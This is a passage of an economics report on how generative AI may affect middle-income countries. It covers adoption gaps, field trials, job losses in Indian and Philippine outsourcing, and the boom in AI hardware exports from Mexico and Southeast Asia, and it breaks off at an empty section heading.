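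Comin and Hobijn developed the method for measuring adoption lags in a 2010 study of 15 technologies, and found that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to measure how intensively countries use a technology, and applied it to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compare each country with the average of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan. For the internet, the average gap is −0.76 in logarithms, which means the average country uses it 47 percent as intensively as the Western group (e^(−0.76) = 0.47).

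| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Cell phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Mechanical spindles didn't reach the average country until about 1909, but countries that had them used them nearly as much as Western countries did. The internet reached the average country by about 1989, but the average country uses it less than half as intensively as Western countries do. Comin (2016) notes that recent technologies such as cell phones reached rich and developing countries within a few years of each other.

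Comin and Mestieri then put the lags and intensities into a growth model. In the model, differences in how technologies spread raise the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual rise by a factor of 3.9. Slow arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains much of it in the twentieth.

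The evidence that lags have shortened is stronger than the evidence that intensity gaps keep widening. A technology's invention date explains 40 percent of the variation in lags, but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. Averaged by period, Comin and Mestieri's intensity figures are about 72 percent for technologies invented before 1860, 40 percent for those from 1876 to 1912, and 54 percent for those since 1950. The last figure falls to 46 percent without three kinds of surgery, for which they had data on few countries. The gap seems to have widened in the nineteenth century and then stayed large, although Comin and Mestieri find that a steady decline in intensity fits the data better than a single break around 1860.

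Leapfrogging may have helped with phones. Average intensity is 48 percent for cell phones and 34 percent for telephones, so skipping the landline seems to have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

### How AI fits the record

The lag in adoption between richer and poorer countries has been shortest for AI. The World Bank estimates that lag at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Using a lower threshold, adoption by 3 percent of the population, it finds that developing countries were six years behind rich ones with the internet and five months behind with ChatGPT.

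More than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries. By March 2024, India, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia were among the top five countries by traffic. But middle-income countries have about four times as many people as high-income ones, so the average person there used ChatGPT roughly a quarter as much as the average person in a high-income country.

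Later figures for people and firms show gaps of varying size:

| Measure | Middle-income countries | High-income comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 | 5.8% (upper-middle), 4.7% (lower-middle) | nearly 25% | about 0.2 |
| Claude use relative to working-age population, November 2025 | about 0.5 (1 = world average) | 2.02 | about 0.25 |
| Firms using chatbots | 20% (six countries) | 34% (United States) | 0.59 |
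| Firms using agents or automating processes | 10% (six countries) | 24% (United States) | 0.42 |

The upper-middle-income figure for ChatGPT is too low as a measure of AI use, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where people use domestic chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao. China has close to half of the group's internet users. If the World Bank's average counts every internet user equally, leaving China out could nearly double the figure, to about 11 percent. That would still be less than half the rich-country rate.

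The World Bank's Claude figure, which comes from Anthropic's data, has about the same ratio as the ChatGPT figure from seven months earlier. The figures cover different chatbots, so comparing them can't prove that the gap stayed the same, but it gives no sign that the gap was closing quickly.

A fixed five-month lag can't fully explain why ChatGPT use is lower in poorer countries. If it did, their use in April 2025 would have matched rich-country use in late 2024, and rich-country use would have had to quadruple in five months to reach 25 percent. ChatGPT did not grow that fast. Some of the difference is therefore a gap in intensity of use, and some may come from a lag that lengthens as use deepens.

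Part of this gap reflects lower income, an effect that Comin and Mestieri remove from their intensity measure, so the ChatGPT ratio of 0.2 is not directly comparable with the internet's 47 percent. The ChatGPT ratio is more useful for adjusting a growth forecast, though, because a country gains only from the AI its people use.

### Firms are closer than people

The World Bank's survey covered about 3,800 firms in six middle-income countries and 392 in the United States. In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5 percent of the surveyed firms used AI in 2022. By 2025 about 40 percent did, the same share as in the United States.

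The survey's estimate of how many firms use AI is less certain. Elsewhere the World Bank reports that less than a fifth of American firms use AI, so this survey probably defines use broadly or reached firms more interested in AI. Comparisons within the survey are safer than comparisons between surveys. Firms also had to remember when they started using AI.

Firms in the six countries lag American firms more in demanding uses of AI. They are 59 percent as likely as American firms to use a chatbot and 42 percent as likely to run agents or automate processes. Most of the gap is among larger firms. A five-person shop in Nairobi can use a chatbot in much the same way as one in Ohio, but a large company that wants AI to process its orders first needs digital records and software that AI can connect to. Because large firms produce much of a country's output, counting all firms equally probably understates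 the gap that matters for GDP.

The choice between the two ratios changes the forecast. With the ratio for agents, Acemoglu's formula gives a lower-middle-income country a gain of about 0.21 percent over ten years. Using the chatbot ratio instead gives:

0.15 × (0.23 × 0.59) × 0.144 ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29 percent

That is a little under half of the American gain of 0.66 percent. The ratio for agents is probably the better guide, since large cost savings require firms to change how they work. That ratio is also close to the internet's long-run intensity of 47 percent, which is reason to doubt that the gap will disappear within a ten-year forecast.

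### The case for scarce expertise

The World Bank is nevertheless optimistic, because it thinks AI can supply expertise that poorer countries lack. Training enough doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers takes generations. If AI could do part of their work, a country would skip some of that training, much as Kenya adopted mobile money instead of building more bank branches.

The argument has three parts. AI can do the harder tasks in an occupation, so people with less training can enter it. It can let less specialized workers take on a task, as when a nurse uses AI to screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a radiologist. It can also make existing experts more productive, for example by helping a teacher plan lessons.

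Forecasts based on Acemoglu's formula would miss much of this gain, because the formula weights each task by its share of GDP. A farmer who has never had an adviser pays nothing for advice, so the task's share is zero and the formula predicts no gain, even if good advice would raise his harvest. The benefit the World Bank describes would be larger in India than in the United States, where most people who need an expert can already find one.

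Some trials support the case for leapfrogging. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers changed their plans in response to AI weather forecasts. Some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third, and others avoided up to $560 in costs. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues randomly offered secondary-school students a six-week after-school program of English practice with a GPT-4 chatbot, supervised by teachers. Students who were offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, a large effect for such a short program. But the comparison group had no extra classes, so some of the gain may have come from the added hours and the teachers.

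Evidence that such projects work at scale is scarce. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank.

### When advice helps only strong businesses

Otis and colleagues ran the trial that most directly tests whether AI can replace a missing business expert. In 2023 they recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen half access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp, while the other half received a standard business guide. They then tracked revenue and profits for several months.

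On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while owners whose businesses had been doing badly lost 8 to 10 percent. Both groups used the adviser, but based on chat records, owners of the struggling businesses appeared to ask about harder problems, where generic advice is less likely to work.

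This differs from the pattern in customer support and writing, where AI has tended to help the least experienced workers most. Those jobs involve many small tasks whose answers are fairly easy to check. A shop owner deciding whether to cut prices has to judge whether the AI's advice suits her street and customers, and she finds out only weeks later whether it did. She still needs some of the expertise the AI is meant to supply. The result fits the possibility Imam and Temple raise, that AI could mainly help people and firms that are already capable.

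Newer models give better advice than GPT-4 did and can ask questions before answering, so the losses among weaker owners may shrink. The trial also covered only one kind of user, whereas the Nigerian students had a teacher in the room and the Telangana farmers received a specific forecast instead of open-ended advice. AI seems most likely to make up for missing expertise when someone has already narrowed the question.

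In the Kenyan trial, every owner in the treatment group could use AI, but average profits stayed the same. This suggests that growth forecasts need to estimate AI adoption and the gains from it separately.

### Language, skills and the price of a phone

M-Pesa ran on text messages, and its users had to do little more than send a number. A chatbot works well only if the model can handle the user's language and the user can describe a problem and judge the reply. Companies train models mostly on text in a few languages, above all English. This affects Portuguese speakers in Brazil and Spanish speakers in Mexico less than speakers of smaller languages in India or Nigeria, because Portuguese and Spanish are widely used online.

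Skills are a harder limit. In sub-Saharan Africa, almost nine out of ten 10-year-olds can't read a simple text, and voice messages only partly solve the problem. Even among firms, the most common reasons for not using AI are lack of knowledge and cost.

Phones themselves may become a bigger obstacle, because AI data centers are buying so much memory that phone makers have to pay more for it. IDC, a market research firm, expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down two-thirds from 533 million in 2025, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). In lower-middle-income countries, $200 is between 4 and 17 percent of the average annual income.

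People can keep old phones longer or buy used ones, so the number of smartphone owners should fall far less than sales of cheap models, if it falls at all. The shortage will most affect people who would have bought their first smartphone in the next few years. A shortage caused partly by AI could slow the spread of AI in the countries where chatbots have the most new users to gain.

The World Bank recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. This approach is closest to how M-Pesa succeeded, because it uses phones people already own. It could bring weather forecasts or crop disease diagnoses to millions of farmers, but it would do little to help factories or insurance companies run AI agents, which is where firms in middle-income countries are furthest behind.

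## Call centers and software services in the Philippines and India

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the source of the customer-support figure in Acemoglu's forecast, covers 5,172 agents who answered questions from small American businesses. About 89 percent of them worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. A forecast for the Philippines has to estimate both how much AI helps these agents and whether foreign companies will keep hiring them.

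### The size of the two industries

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means contracting out office work such as customer support, payroll and data entry, often to another country. Filipino and Indian firms do much of this work for American companies. India also has a larger industry that writes and maintains software for foreign clients.

Cucio and Hennig's *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025) puts the Philippine industry's revenue at $35.5 billion in 2023, up 9 percent from the year before, with North America accounting for 70 percent of its market. The industry employed 1.7 million people, or 3.4 percent of the labor force. The paper gives its revenue as 8.1 percent of GDP in one place and 7.4 percent in another, nearly as much as Filipinos abroad send home. Both figures overstate the industry's contribution to GDP, because revenue also pays for imported software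 and equipment.

India's business process firms employed 1.65 million people in late 2025, according to Inside Retail, about as many as those in the Philippines. That is well under 1 percent of India's workforce. The firms produce about a fifth of the Indian IT industry's output. Taipei Times (2025) puts India's share of the global outsourcing market at 52 percent, while Cucio and Hennig cite an estimate of 15 percent for the Philippines. The two estimates come from different sources and may define the market differently.

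The Philippines has more at stake relative to its size. The task-share formula gives a gain of 0.21 to 0.29 percent over ten years for a lower-middle-income country, which the Philippines was until July 2026. If outsourcing revenue fell by 3 percent, the country would lose about 0.2 percent of GDP, enough to cancel most or all of that gain. The loss would be smaller if displaced workers found other jobs or if firms also spent less on imports.

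### Who gained from the AI assistant

The agents worked, either directly or through outsourcing contractors, for a large American company that sells business software. They answered technical questions in chats that usually lasted about 40 minutes. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent decided whether to use them. Its developers gave extra weight to chats by the best agents when they trained it.

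Agents needed a three-hour training session before they could use the assistant, and there were few trainers, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in output among agents who had the assistant with the change among those who did not yet have it, adjusting for experience. They found that the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent, or 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

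Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, solving about 30 percent more problems an hour. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience working without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

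The assistant also improved agents' written English, especially outside the United States. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. These benefits matter most to countries that export customer support.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the result could be too high if they favored agents who were already improving. However, the estimate rose to 0.55 problems an hour when the economists used the date a team first got access instead of each agent's own date. A pilot that gave the assistant to a random half of about 50 workers had similar results. A bigger limitation is that contractors often failed to record whether agents had solved the customer's problem, so the 15 percent figure comes from only part of the sample. It also comes from one company and a model that is now several generations old.

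Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show what happened to employment or pay. It also does not show who kept the gain. An agent who solves 15 percent more problems an hour needs 13 percent fewer hours for the same work. If the contractor bills by the hour, the American client pays 13 percent less, and the Philippines loses export revenue unless the client sends more work or pays a higher rate. Agents may keep part of the gain, because managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of agents' pay.

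### More agents or fewer

The number of agents a company needs is the number of calls divided by the calls each agent can handle. If each agent handles 15 percent more calls, the company needs 13 percent fewer agents, unless the lower cost leads to 15 percent more calls. If AI also answers some calls by itself, call volume must grow even more to keep the same number of agents employed.

According to The Tatva, the co-founder of LimeChat, an Indian startup that sells customer-service chatbots, says that a client paying 100,000 rupees a month automates the work of at least 15 agents. That works out to at most about 6,700 rupees, well under $100, for each agent's monthly work.

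Suppose a call center takes 225,000 calls a month. Each agent handles 1,500 calls and costs 25,000 rupees a month, so a call that an agent handles costs 16.7 rupees. At LimeChat's price, a call that AI handles costs 4.4 rupees. LimeChat says its bots handle 70 percent of its clients' customer complaints, and the table applies that share to this hypothetical call center. The table leaves out the price of the assistant.

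| | Agents needed | Average cost per call (rupees) | Monthly calls needed to keep 150 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 150 | 16.7 | 225,000 |
| Agents with an assistant (15% more calls each) | 130 | 14.5 | 259,000 |
| Bot takes 70% of calls, all equally long | 45 | 8.1 | 750,000 |
| Bot takes 70% of calls, and the rest take twice the average time | 90 | 13.1 | 375,000 |

The last row is the most realistic of the bot cases, because a bot will mostly take the easy calls. In that case costs fall by 21 percent, but the center needs 67 percent more calls to keep all its agents. Customers call because a product is faulty or a bill is confusing, so cheaper support won't make them call that much more. The extra calls would have to come from companies that have never offered phone support or that now provide it in their own countries. That is plausible with an assistant, where the center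 needs only 15 percent more calls, but much less likely with a bot.

Low wages offer these agents little protection, although they delayed robots in China by a decade or so. In the last row, the bot does the work of 60 agents for 700,000 rupees a month, so it saves money wherever an agent costs more than about 11,700 rupees a month. Foreign clients compare the bot's cost with what the outsourcing firm charges, which is far more than an agent's wage. Philippine firms earned about $21,000 per worker in 2023, or roughly $1,700 a month.

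These prices are a vendor's claims and may leave out the cost of setting up the bot and fixing its mistakes. LimeChat says it has helped automate 5,000 jobs in India. At its quoted price, its 2024 revenue of $1.5 million would correspond to replacing about 1,600 agents. Growth in 2025 could explain the difference, but the company may also be counting jobs that its software only partly replaced. The 5,000 jobs would be 0.3 percent of India's business process workforce.

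### What employers advertised after ChatGPT

Economists at the World Bank and AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, studied 555 million online job ads in 84 countries from early 2021 to mid-2025. They split occupations into halves by how easily AI could replace the worker and compared ads for the two halves before and after ChatGPT came out, controlling for each occupation's exposure to AI and sensitivity to interest rates. AMRO's *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026) summarizes the design.

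Liu, Wang and Yu had used the same approach on 285 million American job ads. It allows for exposure because AI can help workers as well as replace them. Suppose AI could speed up as many tasks for a lawyer as for a data-entry clerk, but clients still need the lawyer. If ads for clerks fall by 10 percent and ads for lawyers by 4 percent, the method attributes the difference, about 6 points, to replacement. A general hiring slump affects both occupations, so it cancels out.

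In high-income countries, job ads for the easily replaced occupations fell by 5.8 percent relative to the others, and the gap grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the fall was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The World Bank attributes the difference largely to lower adoption of AI.

That middle-income average is probably a poor guide to forecasts for India and the Philippines, because it mostly reflects countries without call centers serving Americans. Among countries with similar incomes, ads fell more where people used AI more, had more schooling, spoke better English and specialized more in digital services trade. The outsourcing industries in India and the Philippines depend on good English and trade in services.

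Results for South Asia support this view. The World Bank used job ads from 196,202 firms there and estimated that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure reduced ads by 1.6 percent after ChatGPT came out. In the most exposed white-collar occupations, where AI can easily replace people, monthly ads fell by about 20 percent.

The World Bank also compared three types of firm. Local branches of foreign multinationals and South Asian firms with customers abroad cut their job ads more than firms that sell only at home. The Bank suggests that multinationals can easily move an automated task to another country, while local firms have been slower to adopt AI. American robots affected Mexican workers similarly, through decisions made by customers abroad. But multinationals may also have been cutting costs for other reasons, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

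China differs because most of its office workers serve Chinese employers. *Generative artificial intelligence causes displacement for white-collar workers* uses over one million Chinese job ads from 2018 to 2024. AI reduced hiring most for entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers, and more in large, rich cities. Places with lower labor costs held up better, consistent with the wage threshold for automation. Zhang Dandan, a Peking University economist, told Caixin in *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that Chinese employers have mainly cut new entry-level hiring and laid off few existing workers. American payroll data show the same pattern.

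The Chinese results are the best evidence so far that AI can reduce office hiring for domestic customers in a middle-income country, which is where a white-collar bypass would have to happen. But there is another possible explanation. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) shows that Chinese ads for jobs requiring AI skills fell sharply in 2023, mainly because the industries hiring for those skills had shifted from expanding to cutting costs. If employers cut back on AI specialists that year, they probably cut other well-paid office jobs in the same industries for the same reason. Comparing occupations doesn't control for a slump concentrated in technology firms, only for one that affects all occupations equally.

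### What online job ads miss

Job ads show that employers want to hire, but they don't show layoffs, pay cuts or canceled contracts. One ad can represent a single vacancy or hundreds. Many jobs in middle-income countries are never advertised online, because employers hire through relatives, walk-in interviews or colleges. PwC warns that ads give only a partial picture of China for this reason, and the World Bank says its data do not fully represent poorer countries. The jobs that do appear online are mostly formal office jobs, so ads are better evidence about call centers than about the whole labor market.

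High staff turnover also means that call centers can shrink quickly without layoffs when they cut hiring. Industry estimates in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper suggest that 60 percent of contact-center agents leave each year. At that rate, a center with 1,000 agents has to hire 600 people a year to stay the same size. If it cuts hiring by 20 percent, to 480, it will have about 880 agents after a year and eventually settle at 800.

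Ads can also fall while the number of jobs stays the same. The AI assistant made new agents less likely to quit. If turnover dropped from 60 to 50 percent, the center would need to hire only 500 people a year, and its ads would fall by 17 percent. So the 20 percent fall in South Asian ads could reflect fewer jobs, fewer resignations or both. Headcounts are a better guide than ads to which happened.

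### Headcounts in India

India's business process firms added a net 177,000 workers in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23. In each of the next two years they added fewer than 17,000, or about 1 percent growth a year, according to figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital in Inside Retail. Lower turnover can't explain the slowdown, because net figures already account for people who leave.

AI probably explains only part of the drop in hiring. Growth fell sharply in 2023–24, when few companies were using capable chatbots to serve customers, and the earlier figures reflect a pandemic boom in demand for digital services. A return to normal demand and cost-cutting by clients would account for much of the first year's drop, but they explain less with each year that hiring fails to recover.

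Hiring has not recovered since. India's top IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the fiscal year that began in April 2025, down from thousands a year earlier, according to Hiru News. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of the largest, cut 12,000 jobs in 2025. If most of those cuts fell within the nine months, the other firms were still growing a little. The Star's *Code red for India’s coders* (2026) reports that hiring in call centers and back offices has slowed almost to a halt.

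Some job losses have more to do with paying for AI than with using it. Oracle, an American software company, cut 12,000 jobs in India in April 2026 while reportedly raising its spending on AI. Indian IT companies lost $68.6 billion in market value in February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that let businesses automate more of their work with Claude. The drop reflects investors' fears about the future and is weak evidence of what has happened to jobs.

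Young graduates are likely to lose the most, in software as in call centers. Gambacorta and colleagues report that AI raised the output of junior software developers by 21 to 67 percent in experiments, compared with 7 to 26 percent for senior ones. But they point out that junior jobs contain more routine tasks that AI could take over. Pramod Bhasin, who set up India's first call center in the 1990s, told Reuters that new college graduates would be affected most.

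AI is also creating work in India. TCS was earning $1.8 billion a year from AI services by January 2026, and other firms hire people to label the data that AI companies use for training. The World Bank reports that India leads middle-income countries in the share of job ads that list AI skills. In the first half of 2025, however, that share was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40 percent of the AI jobs in poorer countries in 2024, so few of these jobs would suit former call center workers.

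Cucio and Hennig summarize a 2023 study of India in which Copestake and colleagues found something similar before chatbots spread. Jobs requiring AI skills paid much better but went to a small group of workers in a few industries and places. Workers lost jobs mainly in older firms that had not adopted AI. If that still holds, an Indian outsourcing firm that avoids AI to protect its staff may lose more workers than one that uses it.

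### Evidence for the Philippines

Gambacorta and colleagues write in a Bank for International Settlements bulletin that early evidence points to negative effects in call centers and business process outsourcing in India and the Philippines. They cite Cucio and Hennig (2025) and Singh (2025).

Cucio and Hennig measured exposure to AI, not job losses. They matched the occupations of about 80,000 employed people in the Philippine labor force survey of October 2022 to two scores. One is the exposure score that Felten and colleagues built from American occupational data. The other estimates how likely AI is to help the worker, based on features of the job such as responsibility for other people. The survey took place a month before ChatGPT came out, so it can't reflect any jobs lost to ChatGPT or its successors.

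About a third of Filipino workers had occupations with above-median exposure to AI. AI seemed more likely to help than replace 61 percent of them. The rest, about 14 percent of the workforce, were at risk of replacement. The proportion of jobs at risk was highest in outsourcing. This is a good reason to expect job losses in Philippine call centers, but those losses are a prediction.

Cucio and Hennig's paper has only second-hand reports of job losses. The Philippine labor department has acknowledged that Filipinos are already losing jobs to AI, and a call-center union has complained about the same thing, but the paper gives no count from either. It also cites a 2017 ILO study that estimated 89 percent of the outsourcing workforce was at high risk of automation. Six years later the industry's revenue was still growing by 9 percent a year, so an industry can keep growing for years despite a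 high exposure score.

Singh's evidence is harder to judge because the bulletin's reference list contains neither work, and a surname and a year aren't enough to identify Singh's. The bulletin's sentence is therefore not proof that AI has already cut jobs in Philippine call centers. For India, the headcount figures are better evidence than either citation.

### Could AI send more work abroad?

AI also makes it easier for a company in Ohio to use an agent in Manila or Gurgaon. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied improved agents' English. *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (Independent on Saturday, 2025) describes software that Indian call centers now use to change an agent's accent during the call. Some American companies keep customer support at home because customers dislike foreign accents, and those companies now have less reason to pay American wages.

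Researchers disagree about whether this extra demand outweighs the jobs that AI replaces. The World Bank lists three findings:

- Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries, because firms that became more productive bought more from abroad.
- Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect in American trade data.
- Betai and Chen (2026) found that generative AI reduced outsourcing on online platforms, where companies hire freelancers in other countries.

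The findings conflict less than they seem to. Stapleton and O'Kane wrote before ChatGPT, when AI mostly made predictions and could not hold a conversation, so their result may not apply to today's chatbots. Betai and Chen studied a market where a client can stop ordering at once, while a company with a three-year contract and hundreds of agents in Manila can't switch as easily. Cucio and Hennig cite a related study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that after generative AI became public, freelancers in writing-related work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Changes on freelance platforms may therefore be an early sign of what will happen to call centers when their contracts come up for renewal, but many of the freelancers' tasks were simpler than a 40-minute technical chat.

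Customers' preferences could also slow the change. An executive at Teleperformance, a large call-center company, told the Independent on Saturday that customers may still want reassurance from a person. This is a company's hope for its own business, but it fits the worked example, in which difficult calls still need agents.

The World Bank's expectations for Egypt depend on which exports it counts. It lists Egypt, with Jordan and Morocco, among regional hubs for service exports where losses from AI could be substantial. In the same report, it expects AI to raise employment in Egypt's export-linked jobs, because many are in sectors such as wholesale and retail, where AI is more likely to help workers than replace them. Both could happen, but a new job in wholesale trade would be of little use to a graduate who expected to work in a call center.

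Even if companies send more office work abroad, India and the Philippines may not get it. Both won their contracts partly because so many of their people speak English. Software that corrects grammar, changes accents and translates speech gives that ability to workers in countries that used to lack it, some of which have lower wages. The World Bank expects better machine translation to let more countries export services. A call center in Manila could lose its contract to a chatbot in Texas or to cheaper agents in another middle-income country, but a forecast for middle-income countries as a group would show a loss only if the work went to the chatbot.

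## Exports of AI hardware from Mexico, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam

Mexico now supplies a record 36.8 percent of American imports of computer equipment, more than Taiwan or China, according to El Economista's *México se afianza como primer exportador de equipo de cómputo a EU* (2026). If a chatbot in Texas replaces a call center in Manila, there is a good chance that workers in Mexico assembled the servers it runs on.

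Task-based forecasts leave this income out, so they give Mexico the same result whether it exports a million servers or none.

### From minerals to data centers

The supply chain for AI hardware starts with mining. Chip factories print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Most of the advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Packaging plants then cut the wafers into chips, seal each chip in a casing with electrical contacts, and test it. Other factories make circuit boards, drives and power supplies. Assembly plants build these parts into servers, which technology companies use in data centers to train and run AI models.

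Malaysia has packaged and tested chips since the 1970s. Thailand makes hard drives and circuit boards, and Viet Nam assembles phones and other electronics and packages some chips. Mexico is near the end of the supply chain, assembling servers close to the American data centers that buy them. China works at almost every stage. The World Bank notes that only a few countries carry out the most valuable stages, such as chip design, because they need so much capital, research and specialized skill.

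The AI supply chain employs miners, construction workers and machine operators, whose jobs change little from using generative AI. In Viet Nam, for example, the World Bank expects only small productivity gains from AI because so many export jobs are in manufacturing, but the country's factories could earn far more from making AI hardware than from using AI.

### How large the boom is

The World Trade Organization (WTO) counts chips, processors and data transmission equipment among its "AI-enabling goods". In 2023 these goods made up about 13 percent of world goods trade, and by late 2025 their share was close to 17 percent. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) values trade in these goods at $4.18 trillion in 2025, up 21.9 percent in a year, and attributes 42 percent of the growth in world goods trade to them.

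The boom has since accelerated. AI-enabling goods accounted for 47 percent of the growth in the value of world goods trade in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). The total value of that trade grew by 15 percent, so if AI-enabling goods made up about 16 percent of it before, they now make up about a fifth.

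Not all of this trade is due to AI. A chip on the list may end up in a car or a phone, and the WTO attributes part of the rise since 2023 to a recovery in electronics after two weak years. Prices also affect the figures. World goods trade grew by only 3.5 percent in volume in the first half of 2026, and the WTO attributes its faster growth in value to expensive energy and strong demand for AI-enabling goods.

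Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of exports of these goods, or 39 percent under a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve. The World Bank lists China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, in that order, as the largest developing-country exporters in 2025. It also says this third is split almost equally between lower- and upper-middle-income countries, which would give each group about 17 percent. That is hard to believe, since China is an upper-middle-income country and alone has 18 percent of world trade in AI-enabling goods, according to the trade-credit insurer Allianz Trade.

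Mexico's share of world exports of AI goods rose from 2.6 percent in 2023 to 4.8 percent in the first half of 2026, Tapia (2026) reports in *México casi duplica su peso exportador en bienes para la IA*. Only South Korea and Viet Nam gained more share. Tapia puts Malaysia slightly ahead of Mexico, whereas the World Bank's ranking for 2025 puts Mexico ahead. The order of countries with such similar shares depends on how statisticians count exports, and for Viet Nam the WTO has to use other countries' trade records.

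Mexico's computer exports reached $82.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up 172 percent from a year earlier, while its car exports grew by 1 percent under American tariffs (Martinez, 2026, *Mexico AI Servers Drive a US$82.9 Billion Export Surge*). By a separate count, sales to the United States grew by 96.3 percent (El Economista, 2026, *México, primer exportador de equipo de cómputo a Estados Unidos*).

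Mexico's exports totaled $247.6 billion from January to April, according to central bank figures in Vanguardia's *Impulsa IA exportación de equipos de cómputo* (2026). At the monthly rates for that period, computers make up more than a fifth of the country's exports, although servers were a marginal product until recently.

### What an assembled server adds at home

Export figures record the full price of a product each time it crosses a border, including the cost of imported parts. GDP counts only value added, which is the price minus the cost of bought-in parts and services. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam as manufacturing and re-export hubs, so the gap between their exports and the value they add could be large.

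The table follows an invented server that sells for $100,000.

| Stage | Imported parts | Export price | Value added at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and memory (Taiwan, South Korea) | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Wafers and drive parts (Taiwan, Japan) | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Smaller chips, packaged and tested (Malaysia) | $6,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Hard drives (Thailand) | $6,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
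| Finished server (Mexico) | $90,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $202,000 | $100,000 |

Trade statistics would record $202,000 of exports for a $100,000 server. Mexico exports by far the most but keeps only a tenth of the value, while Malaysia and Thailand keep 40 percent of theirs. In practice, much of the $70,000 in the first row would go to the American company that designed the processors.

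If the processors became $20,000 more expensive, the value of Mexico's exports would rise by 20 percent without any extra work for Mexican assemblers. Higher processor prices probably account for some of the 172 percent increase.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the boom's contribution to Mexican growth. Computer exports were about $52 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Mexico's GDP is roughly $2 trillion a year, or $1 trillion in six months, so the gross increase is about 5 percent of GDP. If Mexico keeps 10 percent of the value, as in the table, the gain is about 0.5 percent of GDP, and if it keeps 30 percent, the gain is about 1.6 percent.

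Even these figures overstate the gain, because they are calculated as if the assembly workers would otherwise have produced nothing, and they include profits that belong to the plants' foreign owners. The gain is also a one-time increase. If exports stay at $82.9 billion next year, GDP will remain higher, but server exports will add nothing to that year's growth.

### Data centers in Malaysia, Brazil, India and Thailand

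Some middle-income countries also host the servers. Data centers attracted more than a fifth of the world's foreign investment in newly built facilities in 2025, according to the WTO. The World Bank describes this investment as an important source of foreign exchange and growth for Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia.

Most of the money invested in a data center probably leaves the country again to pay for equipment. The WTO cites estimates that 70 to 90 percent of spending on computer equipment and on recent AI investment goes to imports. At that rate, a $1 billion data center in Brazil would add $1 billion to investment and $700 million to $900 million to imports, leaving $100 million to $300 million of spending in the country. The local share would be higher if the building and its power supply made up much of the cost.

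Building a data center provides construction work for a year or two, but the finished center needs few people to run it. The World Bank calls data centers' potential to create jobs a subject for debate. A center uses electricity for as long as it runs, and one that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as 219,000 households using 4,000 kilowatt-hours each.

The World Bank reports that data centers are already affecting energy demand and prices in Brazil, Malaysia, India and Thailand. If power plants and grids don't expand fast enough, households and factories pay higher electricity bills. A Thai electronics exporter could therefore lose some of its gains from the AI boom to these bills.

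Hosting data centers could still help a country use AI. Filippucci and colleagues recommend local data centers because these give firms fast and reliable access to advanced models. They also use the number of data centers per person as one predictor of AI adoption. But a data center in Malaysia may mostly serve customers abroad, and a Malaysian firm can use a chatbot that runs in another country.

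### How durable the gains are

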